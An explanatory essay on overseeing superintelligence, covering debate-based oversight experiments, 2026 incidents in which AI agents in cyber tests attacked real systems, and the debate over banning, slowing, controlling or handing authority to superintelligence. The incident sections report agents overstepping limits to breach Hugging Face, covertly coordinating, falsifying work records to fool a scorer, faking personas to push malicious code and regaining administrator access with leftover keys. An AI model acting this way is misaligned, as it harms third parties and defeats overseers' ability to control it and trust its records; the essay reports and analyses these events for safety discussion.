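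Later researchers tried to give the weaker judge more help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a story they could not read. Two stronger models that had read it argued for opposite answers and could quote from it. The debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models from 48% to 76%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found a similar benefit when the judge lacked access to a text, but mixed results on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacked ability. A superintelligence's supervisors would lack both access and ability, and a debater can't make up for missing ability just by quoting a text.

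How much this matters depends on how much stronger the system is than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other. They used the results to estimate how well oversight would work through a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. With the system at the top 400 Elo points above the first supervisor in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9% in a war game. The estimates fell further for larger gaps.

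In all of these experiments, the researchers could score the judges because they knew which answer was right or who had won. Nobody has yet found a way to run the same experiment on advice such as refusing a ceasefire, where there is no known right answer.

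## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests. Much of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Words such as "believed" below describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

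### The breach of Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a named flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were told to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

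Some of the 898 tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Tens of thousands of agents took part, and each was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, one with an impossible task started leaving messages for the others in a service that supplied them all with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

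According to a shorter post of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task within four hours. They could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the named flaw. They therefore spent days trying to deceive a checker that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

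The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because agents were looking for information there about how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way in. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join, and about 700 took part in all. They ran their own commands on the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many agents wrote that this was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what an agent did. The version of their report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to join.

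Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were probably the intruders until 20 July, after an alert about strange activity on its network. It announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Its staff stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the experimental model.

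Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In May, agents in training were already leaving one another notes. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of the software service. It blocked the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident managers had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

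### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest cases dated from April. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment.

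The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
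- An experimental model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber tests that day and had identified every case by the next day. The two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. The public registry's security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour.

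AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had told them what they must not do with it. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions happened during one long episode.

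In one episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

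On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped the agents.

### How far control slipped

| Tests | Number involved | When it began | When the testers noticed | How it stopped |
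|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | 8 July, with similar conduct since May | 19–20 July | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, Hugging Face shut out the rest, and OpenAI ended the tests |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs | April | 23–24 July | One model stopped itself, and Anthropic later halted all cyber tests |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | 25 July | 28 July | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |

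People set all the tasks, but nobody approved the steps the agents chose. The agents at OpenAI were more autonomous because they also directed one another. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

The agents were opaque mainly because they produced so much text. They wrote down their plans, often very frankly, and specialists could follow most of their methods afterwards, but nobody was reading the text at the time. The investigators later had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

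In at least 96 transcripts, an agent also falsified the record by making it show a result that did not come from the command the agent appeared to run. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Wider use of the method would still have been a problem for a supervisor who relied on the same records.

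People regained the ability to stop the agents, so none of this amounts to loss of control. The agents at OpenAI also did not try to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs and make them fail their tasks, so that the others could learn something. However, the agents gathered much more login information and computer access than any single task needed, which is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts.

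The most worrying episode for control came on 19 July, when agents running on a different experimental model used key material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this. Some of the damage was also irreversible, because agents had copied private Hugging Face data to public pages, and nobody can be sure of removing every copy.

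### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training of new models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy. This pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training. Anthropic's post of 31 August describes a narrower pause, which lasted several weeks and applied to its higher-risk training environments.

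Despite these measures, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and within days paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

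On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision suggests that the summer's repairs had not solved the problem, although a company's internal tests are weaker evidence than an outside investigation.

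According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off the models' power. But Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI had connected the break-in to its own agents, and a company would lose money by cancelling a product to advertise it.

### Faulty tests or misdirected agents?

Anthropic calls its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, people asked agents to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them and set up the tests badly. The agents then did roughly what people asked, but in the wrong place. Anthropic's models had good reason to think everything they met was part of the exercise, and AISI never told its agents to leave real people alone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the agent his company studied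 "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

OpenAI has some experimental support for this view. In preliminary trials, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. Even that reduction might not have been enough. If it had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, one successful agent among them could still have shown the others how to get in, as happened on 11 July.

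The other reading is that the agents tried so hard to succeed at their tasks that they overrode limits they had understood. A configuration error explains how an agent could reach Hugging Face, but not why it continued after writing that Hugging Face was off limits. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 has a similar gap. The company says that when the model recognised a real system and continued, it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

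Agents have also tried to bypass security when nobody asked them to hack. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, and when the agent could not open some of the files it needed, it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Irish Examiner's *‘Exploit every vulnerability’* describes a laboratory test in which a team of agents had to look up information for the employees of an imaginary company. Nobody told them to bypass security. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports that agents in such experiments disabled security defences and smuggled out secrets. However, the experimenters had told the lead agent to have its subordinates "creatively work around any obstacles", which is close to inviting them to bypass security.

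OpenAI's records also suggest that the conduct came from training. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no control for setting it. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there, and the training process rewarded it. Such probing became more common during one of the experimental model's training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security.

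The second reading fits the attack on Hugging Face better, because the agents understood their stated limit and broke it. The first fits Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's test, where the model held a false belief that its instructions had encouraged. AISI's case is harder to classify. Its agents had no rule about the internet to override, and in some runs a faulty prompt made them think that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, and inventing people to deceive a stranger goes well beyond misunderstanding the scope. AISI is still unsure to what extent its agents thought they were in a fictional scenario.

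### What would decide between them

Researchers would learn the most by giving the same models ordinary work with a clear written limit and an easy way around it. They could vary whether the task was possible and whether the model had reason to think it was in a simulation. If agents crossed the limit only in hacking tests, or only when they believed they were in a simulation, faulty tests would explain most of what happened. If they crossed it in routine work while acknowledging that it applied to them, the problem would be what training had taught them to pursue.

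Claude broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs. This low count offers only limited reassurance because it does not show how often Claude reached a real system and left it alone.

Independent researchers would also need to study how the behaviour arose in training. METR has called for such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's work at OpenAI in August was much narrower. OpenAI set the dates, excluded the question of training and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also could not run the experimental model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

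Knowing whether faulty tests or the agents' pursuit of a goal was to blame would not show what a superintelligence would do. If the tests were to blame, better ones would help with present models, but a much more capable system might find weaknesses even in an environment that its builders had set up correctly. If the agents' pursuit of a goal was to blame, that goal was a good score on a test lasting a few days, and it came from training methods that OpenAI says it is changing. A superintelligence might have different goals, good or bad.

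The agents also made mistakes that a superintelligence presumably would not make, such as treating the correct year as proof that they were in a simulation. Better judgement might lead a system to recognise that a target is real and stop, as Anthropic's newest model did. It might equally help a system with bad goals avoid the alerts that exposed these agents. Anthropic thinks its three cases are consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautions that they were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

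## Prevent it, slow it, keep control or hand over: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

Better tests and different training might prevent another summer like that of 2026, but they would not settle what to do about an actual superintelligence. In 2025 and 2026 people argued for four answers: forbid anyone to build it, approach it slowly, build it but keep people in charge, or let it govern once people are sure it is aligned. Some people hold more than one of these views, since one can go slowly now and hand over control later. Nobody has tried any of the four on a superintelligence.

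### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

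The ban would end only if the scientific condition were met and the public gave its permission. Testing may be unable to meet the scientific condition, because researchers can't test a superintelligence before it exists and the good behaviour of weaker systems is poor evidence of how it would behave. They would need a theory of alignment that convinced most experts in advance. If nobody finds one, the ban becomes permanent, which many of the signatories would presumably accept.

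A ban on a level of ability is also hard to enforce, because developers find out what a model can do only after training it. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares instead called for a treaty under which nobody could run more than a small number of advanced chips without international monitoring.

The argument for a halt is that if MIRI is right that human extinction is the expected result of building a superintelligence with present methods, no benefit could justify the attempt, and nobody would get a second try. Someone who thinks MIRI is far too confident might still support a halt, because it would also reduce the danger of mass unemployment, war over AI and criminals using powerful models.

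Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looked back on the year since the book of that name appeared. They pointed to the spread of coding agents, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI. These events support the book's claim that developers don't reliably control what they build. They provide much less evidence about extinction, which depends on what far more capable systems would do.

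Much of the opposition to this campaign comes from people who also fear superintelligence. Scott Alexander supports a global pause that countries can verify, but in autumn 2026 he criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters tell careful companies to stop, careful employees to resign and careful countries to ban AI progress, whatever anyone else does. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander objects that if the race continues anyway, survival depends on how seriously the remaining developers take alignment, and SURA removes the people who take it most seriously.

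Alexander gave a more than 90% chance of success to a really good version of this fallback, in which careful developers keep a lead and use it to solve alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance therefore lies in the fallback. But he thinks resignations do raise the alarm, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build dangerous AI anyway.

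None of this counts against a treaty that binds everyone, but it is harder to say how long such a treaty could last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander takes nuclear agreements as the precedent. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the last arms treaty with the United States, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and training methods also improve, so a project that now needs a data centre the size of a city might eventually fit into a university laboratory, where inspectors would struggle to find it. Supporters of a ban can reply that it needs to last only until researchers have solved alignment. That is a good reply, but it makes the ban a very strict way of slowing development rather than preventing it.

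### Slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. By November OpenAI had evaluators that Zvi described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

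Paul Christiano made a more urgent case in three public lectures that November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes makes models cheat more skilfully. He thinks AI will soon automate AI research, and that a swarm of models beyond anyone's control could try to overthrow a government, perhaps successfully, as early as 2027. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

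He also argued that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main things missing were a view of people as obstacles and an ambition to take over completely. But those two things make up most of the motive for a takeover, so the attack is good evidence of what a swarm of agents can do but much weaker evidence of what goals it would have.

Christiano argues for slowing down now, rather than waiting for clearer danger, because security, governance and risk management take time to build and people need them in place before they can slow down sharply later. Suppose it takes two years to train inspectors and agree on standards. If AI research is moving at twice its old pace, as METR found at Anthropic, the inspectors will face models that have advanced as much as they used to in four years.

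A company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't, so executives can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. The industry did not appear to have solved this problem that autumn. By the time Altman had his evaluators, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was about to sell shares to the public, OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2, and Google had two new models.

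*AI 2040* is the most detailed attempt to deal with this. The research group that published it in July 2026 had predicted in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, that an uncontrolled race would end badly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it altogether. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps:

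1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of data centres. The project's researchers estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. All these chips go into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect.
4. The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI ability together, and stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts.
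5. They keep these systems in data centres too secure to escape from, and use them for about a decade of research on alignment.

Neither country has to trust the other. Each must assume its rival has hidden the missing 1.5% of chips and is using them to build a dangerous AI. The researchers calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

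The plan depends heavily on that calculation. If inspectors missed 4.5% of the chips instead of 1.5%, the secret project would have three times the computing power and the deadline would come sooner. The plan also needs two rival governments to agree that superintelligence is both close and dangerous. Alexander admits that the scenario assumes a wise and far-sighted American government, although it has China pursue its own interests throughout. He thinks China might agree because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. An American president would presumably ask why the country in the lead should accept a tie. *AI 2040* answers that otherwise nobody would control the result, but the plan works only if the president believes this.

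### Keeping people in charge

A slowdown would not settle who will be in charge when it ends. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, proposed keeping people in charge by building what he called "humanist superintelligence". These very advanced systems would always serve people and stay within set limits, mostly by focusing on particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. In Bostrom's terms, much of this would be domain-specific superintelligence. The proposal resembles Drexler's bounded services and faces the same objection, that customers will pay for systems that decide more for themselves.

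Other executives also want both general systems and human control. In an essay responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI. Altman said the same month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both men said what they wanted, but not how people would keep authority over something much more capable than themselves.

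Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has tried to explain how people could keep lasting control. As Zvi summarises his proposal, people would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would have to stay more capable than misaligned ones, so that they could keep the misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak does not claim that this is happening. He thinks people would lose control on the present path and that his approach needs a limit on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

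The best argument for human control holds even if machines make better decisions than people. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, made it in a lecture at Harvard. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, he says that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen just because his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. People bear the consequences of their choices, and they made the civilisation in question.

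Ball also describes how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. Once human managers do nothing but slow a company's AI systems down, competition gives the owners a strong reason to stop interfering. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but together these decisions leave nobody with effective authority over the economy. Samuel Butler described people losing control to their machines in much the same way.

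A law could require human approval for large decisions, as laws already require two pilots in an airliner. It would remove the disadvantage only if every competitor had to obey it, including those abroad. It would also have to stop managers from approving everything unread. Ball rejects the loss of human primacy outright, but he concedes that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control. He calls the widespread belief that they won't the "silent consensus", meaning that many people consider the outcome inevitable or can't imagine an alternative, not that they all want it.

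### What Anthropic wants

On 25 November, Madison Mills reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that some employees at Anthropic had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also described an old slide, made public in a lawsuit, that presented the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

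Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, Amodei points out that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it produces better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

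He then separated governing from automating tasks. An AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program does not thereby run the world. He favours much of this automation, but he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he thinks people may prefer to do some jobs themselves.

Most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected from Amodei fit this distinction. For instance, Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give people instructions. Two of his remarks are harder to classify because they concern who gets what and who may use force, which are questions of government. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what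 they think makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first.

An AI that is given enough tasks can also end up governing. An official who lets an AI assess one application for disability benefit has automated a task. If the AI assesses every application and nobody can follow its reasons, the AI in effect decides who counts as disabled, whatever the law says. Amodei's distinction makes clear what he opposes, but a government can't use it to decide when to stop automating.

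Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei to have said in public, though he wondered what "democratic control" would mean in practice. The report is reasonable evidence that some Anthropic employees expect a handover, but poor evidence that the company plans one. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has publicly rejected the idea. The criticism from Anthropic's competitors came while the company led the field and was selling its shares.

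### Handover is not replacement

Few people have defended handover openly and in detail, but Alexander did so in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He first distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AIs should take humanity's place even if people die or lose everything. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests better than human rulers do.

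Successionists do exist. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes people as an intermediate step towards machines, and says she has overheard people in San Francisco call human extinction acceptable if something better follows. She doesn't think the view is popular, and what she herself criticises is handover.

Alexander argues that a state exists to provide services such as public order and the redistribution of wealth. He says people would let robots collect the rubbish if robots did it better and more safely, and he sees no reason to exempt the president, supposedly a public servant. He then describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest.

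**Kemalist AI** presumably takes its name from Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of the republic founded by Kemal Atatürk. Would-be dictators now fail partly because soldiers and workers refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces both, anyone who commands the AI army can seize power and keep it. Alexander therefore wants military AIs to be loyal to democracy rather than to any person. The AIs, instead of humans, would then decide whether to obey an order to overthrow the constitution. It would be very hard for humans to take that decision back, because an army that let officials change its loyalties would give no protection against those officials. Alexander doesn't discuss the danger shown by the Turkish example, where the army removed several elected governments in the name of protecting the republic.

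**President Claude.** Once honest AIs command the army, it becomes tempting to let them replace corrupt politicians too. Alexander imagines an election in which a perfectly aligned Claude 10 runs against four human candidates and is better than them in every measurable way. If it won, a machine would make the executive's decisions, though formally only until the next election. Voters could remove it if somebody counted the votes honestly, the army enforced the result, and a human candidate still knew how to do the job. If AIs commanded the army, as in the first vision, people would depend on one AI to remove another.

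**Parliament of Angels.** Each citizen trains an AI on their political views, and these AIs negotiate and vote on laws. Citizens give up the detailed work of legislation but can override their own AI at any time, so this arrangement is easier to reverse than the previous one, though Alexander ranks it as stronger. It is hard to know when to override. The AI is supposed to vote as its owner would if she were cleverer and better informed, so when it votes for something she dislikes, she cannot tell whether it has misrepresented her or understood the matter better than she does.

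**Night Watchman.** In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI in that role would have the final say over the use of force. *AI 2040* gives the fullest description of something similar. In it, AIs take over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, after researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned. People keep the "policy layer", and the president still makes the daily decisions. But if he tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls them refuses.

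The AI would have to decide where one layer ends and the other begins. If a president postponed an election because of an epidemic, for example, the AI would have to judge whether that was public health policy or the start of a coup. Courts make such judgements today, but they have no army of their own. People could revoke the arrangement only if the AI agreed that they were not staging a coup.

**God.** In the last vision, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo reads Alexander as preferring this vision. People give up the choice of what their civilisation is for, along with any smaller decisions the AI takes over. They could get these back only if the AI chose to return them.

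### Consent and self-determination

Teslo's objection applies even if the AI keeps all its promises. A builder of these systems told her casually that he did not want permanent human disempowerment but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. She could not find the point at which most of humanity would agree to this, or say what democracy would mean afterwards. She describes people in such a world as living in maintained comfort but no longer choosing the direction of their civilisation.

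Alexander would reply that most people have never directed their civilisation anyway, and that a citizen of a well-run country has more control over her own life than a citizen of a badly run one. He has a point, and a fair comparison must use real governments, not ideal ones. But voters can dismiss a bad government without first convincing it that they are right, and in the later visions they lose that power. Voters could consent to the handover in an election, but their choice would bind people not yet born, who could never hold another election.

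His stronger argument is that keeping people in charge always means keeping particular people in charge. If AI removes the need for willing soldiers and workers, "human control" might mean control by a president and a few friends. Anyone who rejects even the first vision has to explain what would stop that small group. Alexander considers alternatives such as requiring several officials to approve every military order, but replies that those officials could conspire. He also considers requiring a majority of voters to approve each order, but thinks this is unlikely to happen.

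### How sure is sure enough?

All five visions assume that the AI is aligned. Alexander expects readers to resist this assumption and asks them to accept it for the sake of argument, which is fair when the question is whether handover would be desirable. In practice, people would have to decide whether to hand over control without knowing whether the AI is aligned.

A small calculation shows how much they would need to know. Suppose that a successful handover brings a gain of 1 compared with carrying on as before, and that handing over to a misaligned system brings a loss of 99. If *p* is the probability that the system is aligned, handing over is worth

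*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 99 = 100*p* − 99

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 99%. If people could reverse the transfer quickly enough to limit the loss to 9, *p* would only have to be more than 90%. Reversible steps therefore need much less evidence than irreversible ones.

Testing can provide some of that evidence. Suppose people start out 80% sure that a system is aligned, and use a test that every aligned system passes and half of the misaligned ones fail. One pass makes them 89% sure, and five passes on independent tests make them more than 99% sure. But if a misaligned system understands that behaving well will get it control of the world, it will pass every time, and people will still be only 80% sure, however many tests they run. Bostrom's point about weak systems applies here too, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

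*AI 2040* proposes spending tens of billions of researcher-years on alignment before handing over any control, and ideally replacing present AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment people can prove. Human-level AIs would do most of this research. Because nobody would fully trust them at first, they would work under guard, with AIs from other companies and countries monitoring them and people investigating anything suspicious. This is more convincing than testing alone, but a proof of alignment needs a definition of alignment, and mathematicians can't define it the way they defined the Riemann hypothesis.

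The calculation also leaves out the danger of not handing over. *AI 2040* emphasises nuclear war, coups and broken treaties, which people can cause without misaligned machines. If carrying on as before has a 20% chance of an equally bad disaster, it is worth −19.8 on the same scale, and handing over is better when *p* is above about 79%. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and his critics is about the chance of disaster without a handover. Someone who thinks human government is heading for catastrophe will accept more doubt about the machine than someone who thinks it will avoid one. The calculation also omits self-determination, and anyone who values that will demand more certainty before handing over.

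### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but says that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, either involves something worse or would soon fall apart. He thinks most company leaders know that handover is unwanted but have no better idea, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will think of something. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" gives a reason why the alternatives would not last. He says that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but the organisations that have succeeded are those that have given more of themselves to the machine.

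In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist and novelist, argues for many competing AI systems in many hands, each checking the others, so that no single machine or government can dominate. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and thinks strict control of AI would encourage it. His proposal answers Alexander's worry about a handful of people with an AI army better than most other proposals do.

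But Naam's plan depends on AI systems being willing to check one another, and hardly any of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Most of those agents ran on the same model, so systems from different companies might do better. Naam also says he would reconsider if he came to believe that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. That is the main premise of the superintelligence argument, so his plan suits a world in which the premise is false.

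The charge of having no alternative is strong against executives who promise both superintelligence and human control. It doesn't work against supporters of a ban, whose alternative is at least clear, and it doesn't show that handover would be stable. Several AIs with different values could come into conflict after a handover. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has a more modest proposal that would be useful under any plan. It wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated, so that people can see how much they are handing over while they can still object.

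### What the stated probabilities mean

News reports often present experts' estimates side by side as if they all answered the same question. The table lists some of the best-known estimates. *Criti-Hype* (Erkan's Field Diary, 2026) notes that Hubinger's figure reached the public through the BBC. MIRI quotes both of Hinton's figures. A dash means the quoted statement sets no limit.

| Person | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
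|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI could kill all humans | The next decade | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | The next 20 years | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | – | – |
| Max Tegmark | Well above 50% | People lose control | The next few decades | A completely unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots |
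| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | – | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Scott Alexander | 25% | "Doom" | – | – |

Hubinger's 10% covers half as many years as Hinton's. At a constant yearly risk, 10% in ten years is 19% in twenty, so Hubinger is nearly twice as pessimistic as Hinton was. Extinction is also only one way for people to lose control. Tegmark and Christiano were describing what would happen without restraint. Christiano hopes people will do better, though he thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high under realistic policies.

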